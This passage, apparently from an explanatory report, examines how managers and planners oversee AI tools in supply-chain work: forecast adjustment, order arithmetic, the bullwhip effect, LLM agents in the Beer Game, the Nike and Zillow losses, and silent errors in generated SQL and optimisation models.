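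Across all 813 managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts, however, those who believed an AI employee had written the documents scored about 16% lower for accuracy than those who believed they had used an AI tool (about 0.37 against 0.44). The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that marked real errors, and both were worse in the "AI employee" group. The "human employee" label produced no comparable decline.

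In the same subgroup, the "AI employee" label raised requests for further review by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. The label also led managers to assign about 9 percentage points less responsibility for the documents to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. A manager interviewed for the study described the attitude to AI mistakes as "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

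The extra requests for review may have been reasonable. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review when they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for requesting one when they had caught most of them, so those who checked less well had more reason to ask. In a company, the second reviewer's time also costs money, and that reviewer may assume the first one read the document carefully. Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers were "kicking it down the road". She recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its work.

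These results are tentative because they come from a subgroup. If the subgroup was 23% of the 813 managers, it contained about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign managers to employers. Organisations with AI agents on their charts tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not produce the same pattern, which makes those explanations less likely but does not rule out others.

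The detailed figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. HCAMag reports the same 16% decline, with little effect on most managers, from a July version newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. This experiment therefore gives a company with no AI agents on its charts little reason to expect that a name alone will make its managers careless.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

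A planner who stops working out order quantities herself may eventually be unable to recognise a bad one. Much of the case for this is theoretical. *The Institutional Window* (2026), for example, uses a result that it credits to Singh and colleagues. In the model, people gain skill when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose skill on cases that they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share h of all cases:

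h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from its failures, and γ is how quickly their skill fades. If φ is five times γ, people must work on half of all cases when the software fails 20% of the time, and on about 91% when it fails 2% of the time. *The Institutional Window* applies the model to radiology and concludes that a department's radiologists would need to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from AI.

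The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn mainly from the AI's failures. The effect disappears if they learn as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. A planner who forecasts sales of 500 cases and then sees sales of 520 has learned something about demand whether or not the software was right. The model may therefore overstate the risk for planners, who usually see the sales figures within weeks. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also uses a model to show that more AI assistance can reduce productivity by affecting how people develop skill. Neither model measures how much skill anyone has lost.

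Writers sometimes cite evidence of overreliance as if it were evidence of lost skill. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The experiment shows how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead people while they are looking at it, but they may have been just as capable as before once the suggestion was gone.

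Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that in Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with a better algorithm did not improve their skills over time, while those with a weaker one did. Each recruiter reviewed only 44 applications, so the experiment was too short to show whether years of using a good tool would erode an experienced recruiter's judgement.

Budzyń and colleagues came closer to measuring lost skill in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that helps find growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. The doctors'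 task also differed a lot from approving orders, because the AI marked possible growths on a live image. The result is a good reason to test whether planners are losing skill, but it can't be used to estimate how much they lose.

In Wharton's discussion of human-AI teams, the host, Prasanna Tambe, suggests that companies periodically take AI away to keep people's skills sharp. A distributor could do this on a small scale by having planners forecast a few orders each month before they see the software's figures. It could also compare those forecasts with actual sales from year to year to see whether its planners were getting worse.

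## Demand forecasts and stock orders

Comparing a planner's forecasts with later sales shows whether she can still predict demand, but she also has to turn each forecast into an order. The right order usually differs from the forecast because it also depends on what the company loses by buying too much or too little. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement with contributions from 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, argues that forecasts should guide stock decisions but "are not a decision rule by themselves".

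### From a forecast to an order

The arithmetic is simplest for a product that a company can order only once, such as paper cups printed for a summer festival. Each case the company is short costs it Cu, usually the lost profit. Each case left over costs it Co, usually the purchase price minus the clearance price.

Suppose the distributor plans to order q cases and considers adding one more. Let F(q) be the probability that demand will be no higher than q. With that probability the extra case goes unsold and costs Co. Otherwise a customer wants it, and having it saves Cu. Adding the case pays as long as (1 − F(q)) × Cu is greater than F(q) × Co, so the best order is the quantity at which

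F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose the software forecasts demand as a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 cases and a standard deviation of 200, so that demand falls between 800 and 1,200 about two times in three. If each case short costs $6 (Cu) and each case left over costs $2 (Co), the ratio Cu / (Cu + Co) is 6 / 8 = 0.75. The best order is therefore the quantity that demand has a 75% chance of not exceeding, which is 1,000 + 0.674 × 200, or about 1,135 cases. Over many such festivals, the distributor would average 164.7 cases left over and 29.8 cases short, at a cost of about $508 per festival.

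| What happens | Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right and the planner follows the rule | 1,135 | $508 |
| The planner orders the forecast itself | 1,000 | $638 |
| The planner adds a buffer and the software adds another | 1,270 | $605 |
| The forecast is 20% too high | 1,335 | $701 |
| The forecast is 20% too low | 935 | $802 |

A planner who sees a forecast of 1,000 cases beside a recommended order of 1,135 may well think the software has made a mistake. If she cuts the order to 1,000, she adds $130 to the expected cost. She can also order too much by entering 1,135 as her forecast, because the software then adds the 135-case buffer again. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes planners who forecast too high because they anchor on their company's service level, the share of demand it aims to meet.

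Both wrong forecasts in the table are off by 200 cases, so they get the same score on an ordinary accuracy measure. The low forecast is considerably more expensive here, because a missing case costs three times as much as a spare one. Misjudging the spread of demand costs less in this example. According to the textbook chapter, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If the planner thought the standard deviation was 100, she would order 1,067 cases, at an expected cost of about $539.

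Some developers train forecasting models to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions rather than the forecasting error. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* calls this decision-focused AI and says it can reduce costs, but warns that the forecasts may no longer match the real distribution of demand. If they do not, a planner would be wrong to treat them as expected sales or pass them to the finance department as a sales forecast.

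Businesses have to reorder most products. A common method is to set a stock target that covers expected sales until the next delivery can arrive, plus a buffer. The business then orders the difference between that target and the stock on hand or on its way. A forecast error makes the target too high or too low, and the business has to correct for it in the next order.

### How planners react to AI forecasts

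*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) compares how planners treat forecasts from AI and from older software. If planners trusted AI blindly, they would change its forecasts less. The study combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based system.

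McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report in the journal article that, in the laboratory, telling people a forecast came from AI made no significant difference by itself. At the retailer, users made significantly larger adjustments to the AI forecasts than to the old model's. In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. They generally cut forecasts that had been too high and raised those that had been too low, and they made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved.

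The laboratory result is better evidence of the label's effect, because the researchers held performance constant. At the retailer, the software changed along with its name, and staff may have adjusted the new forecasts more because they were unfamiliar or because the retailer was still correcting faults. Aloysius suggests that people expect more of AI, so they are more disappointed when it fails. This explanation is plausible, and it describes a form of the aversion to algorithms found in other experiments.

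These results are evidence against blind trust, at least among people who see how their forecasts turn out. Those people may still rely on forecasts too much, because a planner can react to an error only after she learns of it, and by then the order has often gone out. If she accepts a forecast that is far too high and then cuts the next one, which was about right, her average adjustment will not show either mistake.

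### When a planner's knowledge helps

Planners often change forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an older article on four companies, found that staff adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts on average. At a food manufacturer the share was 91%. Four forecasters at a retailer adjusted only about 8%, but they handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so each person made roughly 500 changes a week. They are unlikely to have had new information about the product for every change.

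In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments to the algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products, though the results varied between datasets. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

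Pay and office politics may account for some of the bad adjustments. The textbook chapter describes sales staff who raise a forecast so that the company will stock more of their product, and others who lower it because their bonus depends on beating it. Both groups may already know what demand will be, so training them to forecast better would not help much.

A planner's private knowledge can improve a forecast when it concerns something that will change demand and the model does not already include it. Aloysius gives the examples of a supplier strike, a weather event and a competitor with supply problems. Promotions used to be another example, but many models now include them. If the software has already raised a forecast from 1,000 to 1,300 for a promotion, a planner who adds another 300 counts the promotion twice. To avoid this, she needs to see which events the forecast includes.

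*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment covering about 1,888 products. People improved AI forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. One possible reason is that planners know about slow, definite changes, such as a shop that will close next year, but cannot predict this week's random changes in demand any better than the software. Companies may be tempted instead to send the most erratic products to people for review.

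A planner who knows that an event is coming may still misjudge its effect on demand. The textbook chapter describes a method that Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen published in 2023. Planners only mark that a special event will occur, and an algorithm estimates its effect. The method worked well in a large retail setting, but it probably works less well for events with no precedent in the data, because the algorithm has nothing to base an estimate on.

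Adjustments can also raise profit. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele ran a field experiment with 24 merchants and 17,476 products at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could override the forecast that went into the stock algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. It also found that better forecasts need not mean better profit, which is what the festival example would suggest. The result is evidence against banning overrides, but it comes from one chain, and a company with different staff or a different algorithm may not see the same gain.

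### Measuring whether adjustments help

A company can check its own planners' adjustments fairly cheaply. It has to save the software's forecast before anyone edits it, save the edited version as well, and compare both with demand once that is known. Forecasters call the improvement forecast value added:

value added = average error before adjustment − average error after adjustment

Here an error is the distance between forecast and demand, whichever is higher. In this invented example, a planner changes four forecasts.

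| Product | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast | Demand | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 900 | 600 | 580 | 320 | 20 |
| Lids | 500 | 540 | 490 | 10 | 50 |
| Straws | 300 | 330 | 290 | 10 | 40 |
| Napkins | 700 | 740 | 710 | 10 | 30 |

The average error falls from 87.5 cases to 35, so the value added is 52.5 cases, but three of the four changes made the forecast worse. If the planner had changed only the forecast for cups, her average error would have been 12.5 cases. The textbook chapter reports a similar pattern in a study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average, but small ones, which were more common, tended to reduce it. Companies should therefore look separately at large and small adjustments, at increases and decreases, and at the reasons planners gave.

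All four of her forecasts were also too high. If that continued over many forecasts, the distributor could correct for it. One method, which the chapter attributes to Theil, fits a line through past forecasts and the demand that followed. If the line is demand = 20 + 0.9 × forecast, a new forecast of 500 becomes 470. Fildes and colleagues also found that correcting adjusted forecasts for bias improved them. The correction stops working if the planner's habits change, and she may inflate her forecasts further once she learns somebody is cutting them.

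Sales can understate demand when stock runs out. If the distributor had only 400 cases of cups and sold them all, a forecast of 400 would look perfect even though customers wanted 580. To check its forecasts, the company should leave out weeks when it ran out of stock or estimate the sales it missed. It should also calculate the cost of each error, because 50 cases too few and 50 too many can cost very different amounts. A record of the software's original errors is also useful because a steady rise in them may be a sign of drift.

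### Why order swings grow upstream

A wrong order also affects other companies, because a supplier may treat it as information about demand. The bullwhip effect is the tendency for swings in orders to grow as they pass from shops back towards factories. It can happen even when every company follows a reasonable rule for ordering.

Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each aim to have three weeks of stock, including deliveries on their way, and each expects next week's orders to match this week's. Customers have been buying 4 cases a week, so each business has a target of 12. Then customers buy 8. The retailer has 4 cases left and now wants 24, so it orders 20. The wholesaler takes 20 to be the new weekly demand, raises its target to 60 and orders 68. By the same rule, the distributor orders 260 and the factory starts making 1,028.

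Customers wanted only 4 more cases than usual, but every stage multiplied the increase by four. If customers keep buying 8 cases, the retailer orders 8 the following week. The wholesaler then has far more stock on the way than it needs and orders nothing.

More cautious forecasting reduces the swings considerably. If each business gives the latest order a weight of a quarter, the retailer's forecast rises from 4 to 5, its target rises to 15 and it orders 11. Each stage now multiplies the increase by 1.75 instead of 4, and the factory makes about 42 cases. But every business also responds more slowly if demand really has doubled.

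Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, give a formula for demand that varies randomly from week to week. In their simplified model, the variance of orders grows at each stage by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that the target covers and λ is the weight on the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.25, Γ is about 3.1. After four stages the variance is about 98 times that of customer demand, and the standard deviation about ten times. The model allows negative orders, as if a business could return stock as easily as buy it, so the formula is only a rough guide to real companies.

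Swings in orders can also start inside the supply chain, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The retailer's agent might order 9 cases in one run and 12 in another from the same data. Long and colleagues show that this inconsistency grows as it moves up the chain, just as a change in demand does. Sharing sales data and smoothing forecasts do not make the model's answers consistent.

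### Language models play the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation from the 1960s with the same four stages. Every week each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, players cannot talk to one another, and shipments take two weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 from then on.

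Long and colleagues gave each role to a language-model agent, repeated the game 30 times, and compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech, made up of more than 100 students. Students are a reasonable stand-in for managers, since the researchers cite earlier work in which experienced managers played the game about as well. But the teams' costs over 20 weeks ranged from about $700 to about $8,800, even after the researchers left out a team whose costs were $208,920. A few bad games pulled the average up to $3,207, while the median was $1,735.

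| Agents | Average cost over 20 weeks | Compared with average team | Compared with median team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | +121% | +309% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | −33% | +23% |
| GPT-5 mini with demand data and a budget | $1,596 | −50% | −8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with demand data and a budget | $1,063 | −67% | −39% |
| Qwen | $728 | −77% | −58% |
| Qwen with demand data and a budget | $652 | −80% | −62% |

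The headline cost reduction of up to 80% comes from the last row. The reduction is still large when measured against the median team, and $652 is slightly less than the best student team spent. The result for GPT-5 mini without help is weaker, since it spent a third less than the average team but 23% more than the median one. The paper also gives two names for its best model, a small one from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the detailed results. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which model was used.

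The demand data in the table is the current week's customer demand, which a coordinating program passed to every agent. A five-week history with an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did better with the current figure alone. Instructions also mattered, perhaps more than the researchers suggest. They replaced the general aim of minimising total costs with a more specific one about stock and unfilled orders, and describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. But in their detailed results, GPT-5 mini's average cost rose from $2,142 to $2,620 and Qwen's from $728 to $1,236.

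The same agents' results also varied widely from one run to the next, which the averages don't show. In a longer, 25-week version, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. The standard deviation of its costs was 45% of the average, compared with 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen. The student teams varied even more, but they were made up of different people, while the agents had the same model, instructions and customer demand every time. A company that tested such a system once and liked the result could easily get a much worse one the following month.

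To find the source of the variation, Long and colleagues kept customer demand at 4 cases throughout. Qwen's orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more upstream, and the differences grew over the weeks. Asking the model for each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not solve the problem. The researchers conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy. For example, it overreacted to unfilled orders or neglected beer already on its way, and more samples repeated the same mistakes.

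A spending limit worked better. Capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand reduced Qwen's average cost over 25 weeks by 22% and its worst cost by 45%, and more than halved the variation. The agents could no longer place enormous orders after running out of stock. The researchers knew total demand in advance because they were running a simulation, but a real company would have to base the limit on a forecast. If the forecast were far too high, the limit would be too loose to prevent these orders.

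Training produced the largest gains. The researchers had Qwen play many simulated games with random demand and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than others in the same batch. One shared model learned from all four roles. Its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and its worst run cost $1,353. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Separate companies that each train an agent to cut their own costs could run into the same problem.

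The game is much simpler than a real supply chain, with one product, one customer pattern and no supplier bankruptcies. It is also famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. The cost reductions are therefore weak evidence of what a company would save. The variation between runs is more worrying for companies because it appeared even in this simple setting, although newer models may be more consistent.

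### Were Nike and Zillow cases of overreliance?

In two well-known cases, companies appear to have lost money because they trusted software too much. Judging whether that was the cause requires knowing what the software recommended, what staff could see at the time, and whether they approved the recommendations anyway.

In its statement on the third quarter of its 2001 financial year, Nike reported product shortages, excess stock and late deliveries. Its chief executive, Philip Knight, blamed problems with introducing new systems and processes for planning demand and supply. He also said that Nike had expected a flat quarter, largely because of weak footwear revenue in the United States, so the software does not account for all the disappointing results. Nike and its software supplier, i2 Technologies, disagreed publicly about whether the software or Nike's customisation of it was at fault.

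Knight's account suggests that Nike managed the change of system badly. Planners may have accepted orders that they had reason to doubt, but shortages and surpluses would also follow if the new system received wrong data or passed on correct orders late. Nike continued with the project and later told investors on a call that it had switched on new supply-chain systems in the United States at the end of November 2001. Before shutting down the old system, it shipped more of its December orders than usual, which gave it some protection if the new one failed, whatever the cause.

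The American property company Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers, so it had to forecast each home's resale price. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the business lost about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021, after paying more for homes than Zillow later expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business because home prices were far less predictable than it had expected, and further growth would make its earnings and balance sheet too volatile.

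Zillow's problems went beyond forecasting. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021), the company had stopped signing new contracts a few weeks earlier because of a backlog of renovations and limited operating capacity. Such delays are expensive when prices are moving, because a forecast made for a sale in three months may be wrong for a sale in six. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also lists the amount of capital the business needed as a cause of its closure. The business's revenue had risen 531% in a year, to $1.17 billion.

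Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. Suppose its forecasts were typically off by 5%, or $20,000 per home. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically be off by less than $2 million. If every forecast was 5% too high because the whole market had weakened, the loss would be $140 million. Reviewing homes one at a time would do little to prevent such a loss, because each price could look reasonable compared with the prices of similar homes nearby.

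Zillow overrelied on its forecasts in the loosest sense, since it acted on them and they turned out to be wrong. Its stated reasons do not show that anyone approved prices they had good grounds to reject, but they do suggest that managers underestimated how wrong the forecasts could be and let the business grow too fast for that level of risk. Both companies also had an incentive to blame their losses on an unpredictable market or a difficult software installation, because either is less embarrassing than staff who ignored warnings. Records of what the software recommended and which recommendations staff changed would be much better evidence than a chief executive's explanation.

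## Analysis and planning tools for non-experts

A planner who has bought paper cups for years may notice that 900 cases is too many. She is much less able to spot a mistake when software does work she never learned to do, such as querying a database, building a prediction model or calculating the cheapest delivery plan. New tools let her do all three in ordinary language or with a few clicks, but she usually sees only the answer and not the technical choices the tool made to produce it.

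Software gives an error message when it cannot carry out an instruction. It gives none when it correctly carries out the wrong instruction.

### How a query can triple an order

Companies keep much of their data in linked tables, which analysts search with a language called SQL. A planner might ask, "How much have we ordered from this supplier since January?" A language model translates the question into an SQL query, the database runs it, and the planner sees a total.

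Suppose the distributor placed one order for $10,000 and the supplier sent it in three deliveries. The order has one row in the orders table and three in the deliveries table. The orders table alone contains the answer, but the model may write a query that also uses the deliveries table. That query matches each delivery to its order, which programmers call a join.

| Order | Order value | Delivery date |
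|---|---|---|
| 1047 | $10,000 | 3 March |
| 1047 | $10,000 | 9 March |
| 1047 | $10,000 | 14 March |

The query adds up the order values to $30,000. Every row in the table is accurate, and the database ran the query exactly as written.

The planner may spot the mistake if she remembers the order. It is much harder to see in a large total, and its size depends on how many deliveries each supplier makes per order. Suppose the distributor ordered $400,000 of goods from supplier A, which sends each order in one delivery, and $150,000 from supplier B, which sends each order in three. The query returns $400,000 for A and $450,000 for B, so B looks like the bigger supplier.

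A join can also lose data. The most common kind keeps only orders that have a matching delivery, so the total omits goods still on their way. Duplicated and missing orders may partly cancel out and leave a believable figure. Counting each distinct value once gives the right answer for this order, but it would also count two separate orders for $10,000 as one. A correct query leaves out the deliveries or adds up the orders before joining them to the deliveries.

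Karayannidis (2026), in *Grain Theory*, describes the same fault in a report that combines revenue by sales channel with units sold by product. The fault often doesn't show up in small test databases. If each test order has only one delivery, the join duplicates no rows and the total is right. Karayannidis argues that such errors can reach managers' reports and go unnoticed for months.

### How often generated queries are wrong

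Most wrong queries run without an error message. *AskWise* (2026) reports a test in which the language model Doubao Lite wrote 276 queries that ran but matched neither of two reference answers, and only 11 that failed to run. For GPT Sol, the figures were 177 and 6. Some of the mismatches were harmless, such as the right columns in a different order. Of 100 mismatched queries the researchers examined closely, 46 differed from the reference in their columns, 28 in their tables or joins, and 27 in how they grouped or added up the data. Some differed in more than one way. An AI tool sorted the queries into these categories, so the counts are approximate.

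Giving a model better information about the database can remove most of the visible failures but leave errors that produce no warning. With the tool in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which supplies the database's current structure, only 13 queries failed to run, but 174 ran and returned the wrong result. The paper estimates that 60–70% of these grouped or totalled data at the wrong level of detail, and another 15–20% dropped or reversed a condition. With a reversed condition, a planner who asked for orders that had *not* arrived could get a list of those that had.

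Overall accuracy depends heavily on the questions. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. On the Snow version of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, a benchmark built from business databases, the top system on the leaderboard scores 90.31%. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 1,066 questions from real company work in areas such as finance and human resources. The best system got 15.9% right, even with a document explaining the business rules.

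EntSQL is so hard partly because 96% of its questions require knowledge that is in neither the question nor the database structure. For example, "revenue growth in 2025" depends on what the company counts as revenue and when its financial year starts. Liao and colleagues also gave 212 of the questions to human experts and compared the experts with Claude Code, a coding agent that can run a query and revise it.

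| Information supplied | Claude Code | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and database structure | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| The same, plus a long business document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| The same, plus a short statement of the relevant rules | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Without the rules, the experts got two-thirds of the questions wrong, so people also make mistakes when a definition is missing. Once they had the rules, they could usually apply them, but the agent usually could not. Many of the questions needed long, complicated queries, and the systems date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better on them. With the short rules, average accuracy across all the systems also varied by subject, from 30.4% in human resources to close to zero in finance.

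Benchmarks can contain wrong answers. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report faults in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples they could audit and in 52.8% of a widely used part of the BIRD benchmark. In one example, the question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference answer used a column that also included kindergarten. After the researchers corrected 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first.

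Spider's developers updated their reference queries after that audit, so the 62.8% may no longer apply. Even with perfect reference answers, a leaderboard would not test a tool on a particular distributor's definition of a late order. The distributor could learn more by trying the tool on 50 of its own questions that an analyst has already answered.

### Prediction models that look accurate

Some tools let users build a prediction model without programming. The user uploads a table of past cases and picks the column to predict. The software tries several kinds of model and scores each one on cases it kept out of the training data. The user still has to judge whether the score is meaningful.

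Suppose 30 of the distributor's last 1,000 shipments were late, or 3%. A model that never predicts lateness is right 970 times. Another model flags 60 shipments, and 20 of them turn out to be late.

| | Never predicts lateness | Flags 60 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Late shipments flagged | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| False alarms | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |
| Cost | $30,000 | $11,200 |

The costs are calculated by assuming that each unexpected late shipment costs $1,000, and that following up a flagged shipment costs $20 and prevents the loss. If the software ranks models by accuracy, it will recommend the first model, which is useless. Two other measures show the difference between the models. Recall, the share of late shipments that a model flags, is 0% for the first model and 67% for the second. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 33% for the second model.

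When late shipments are rare, analysts often train the model on equal numbers of late and punctual ones. Unless the software corrects for this, the model's predicted probabilities of lateness will be far too high. If only 3% of shipments are actually late, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 3%, and a predicted 80% to about 11%. The model may still rank shipments correctly by risk, but a planner who takes the 80% literally may pay for express delivery she doesn't need.

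A model can also look excellent because of data leakage, which means that its training data contain information it will not have when it makes real predictions. Suppose the shipping records include a column for compensation, which staff fill in after a late delivery. The model learns that shipments with compensation were late, and it scores almost perfectly on the test cases because their records include that column too. For a shipment that leaves tomorrow, the column is still empty, as it was for past shipments that arrived on time, so the model predicts that the shipment will be on time. In use, the model is therefore no better than one that never predicts lateness.

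Testing on the most recent month would not reveal the problem, because those records are also complete. Somebody has to find out when staff enter each field, or test the model on copies of the records saved at the time of dispatch. If one column accounts for nearly all of a model's success, that column is worth investigating.

Model-building tools have no single error rate, because the same tool can produce a sound model from one table and a useless one from another. Trained researchers also make mistakes such as leakage, where a model learns from information it should not have, which can inflate its test score. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered evidence of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. A planner who has never heard of leakage is unlikely to question a score of 99%.

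### Cheaper plans that nobody can carry out

An optimisation model describes a planning problem mathematically, using quantities to choose, a cost to minimise and constraints, or limits, that any plan must meet. A program called a solver then finds the cheapest plan that meets them. Writing such a model used to require a specialist, but a language model can now draft one from a written description.

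Suppose the distributor's customers need 1,000 cases of cups next week. Its east warehouse delivers for $2 a case but can handle only 600 cases. Its west warehouse delivers for $3 a case and can handle 800. If x is the number of cases from the east and y the number from the west, the model is:

minimise 2x + 3y

subject to x + y = 1,000, 0 ≤ x ≤ 600 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 800

The cheapest plan sends 600 cases from the east and 400 from the west, for $2,400. If the language model leaves out the east warehouse's limit of 600 cases, the solver sends all 1,000 from the east for $2,000 and reports this plan as optimal. It looks 17% cheaper, but the east warehouse can't ship 400 of those cases.

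Leaving a limit out of a model can never raise the reported minimum cost, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. The mistake therefore tends to look like a saving, and a manager comparing two versions of the model has a reason to prefer the faulty one. The solver cannot catch the mistake because it checks the plan only against the limits in the model.

*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that even advanced language models sometimes omit a key constraint, but gives no error rate. In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025) report that, in their experience, language models could describe simple supply chains but could not reliably model a complex industrial one, and that suitable tools for checking a complete generated model did not yet exist. Newer language models may well omit fewer constraints, but someone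 still has to know, for example, that a warehouse has a capacity limit and whether 600 cases is the right figure.

The same researchers report about 90% accuracy on an easier task, in which a language model based on GPT-4 answers questions about a plan by making small changes to an existing optimisation model. That accuracy is useful, but if the errors were independent, someone who asked 20 questions would have about a 12% chance of getting only correct answers.

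### Do users notice?

A benchmark measures a tool's accuracy before anyone reviews its answers, but the number of wrong answers a company acts on also depends on how many its staff catch. If a tool is 90% accurate and staff catch half its errors, the company acts on 5 wrong answers in every 100. If the tool is 94% accurate but staff catch none of its errors, the company acts on 6.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, the closest test of business users, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten people in marketing, sales and business development to find faults in eight analyses by a language model. None had worked in programming or data science. Participants read plain-language descriptions of the methods and results, which the researchers had corrected where necessary to match the code. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a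 bonus.

The participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that nobody found. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Most also failed to notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it explained peaks in sales, though people who work in marketing know how much holidays matter.

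Another task was much like using a no-code model builder. The AI compared two models for predicting sales and chose one with a mean squared error of about 134 million. The square root of that, about 11,600, is a rough guide to the typical error in weekly sales, but it means little to a reader who does not know how much the company usually sells. The data covered only 27 weeks, and the AI tested the models on about six of them. The published code picked those weeks at random, so the models had often learned from the weeks immediately before and after, an advantage they would not have when predicting next month. One participant saw no obvious deficiencies in the method and thought comparing two models was productive.

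Virk and Liu then tried to make the flaws easier for 18 new participants to see. Eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price when the description set out each step separately, but only four of nine did when it also listed technical alternatives to each step. The groups were small, and the analyses came from Llama 3.1, an older model whose mistakes may differ from those of current ones. Still, the warnings and the bonus make it hard to blame the missed flaws on blind trust. People seemed to have trouble applying what they knew to an unfamiliar method.

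Knowing SQL does not make checking easy either. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 20 people who could write SQL the same 12 questions. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o that showed its queries on screen. The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 percentage points if one person whose tool kept timing out is excluded.

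Of the tool users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For example, when asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten tool users submitted a query that also counted people with the surname Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. Such errors are not unique to AI, since they also accounted for 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote their own queries. Ipeirotis and Zheng did not test people who don't know SQL, who could not have read the queries.

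### Faster answers and wider access

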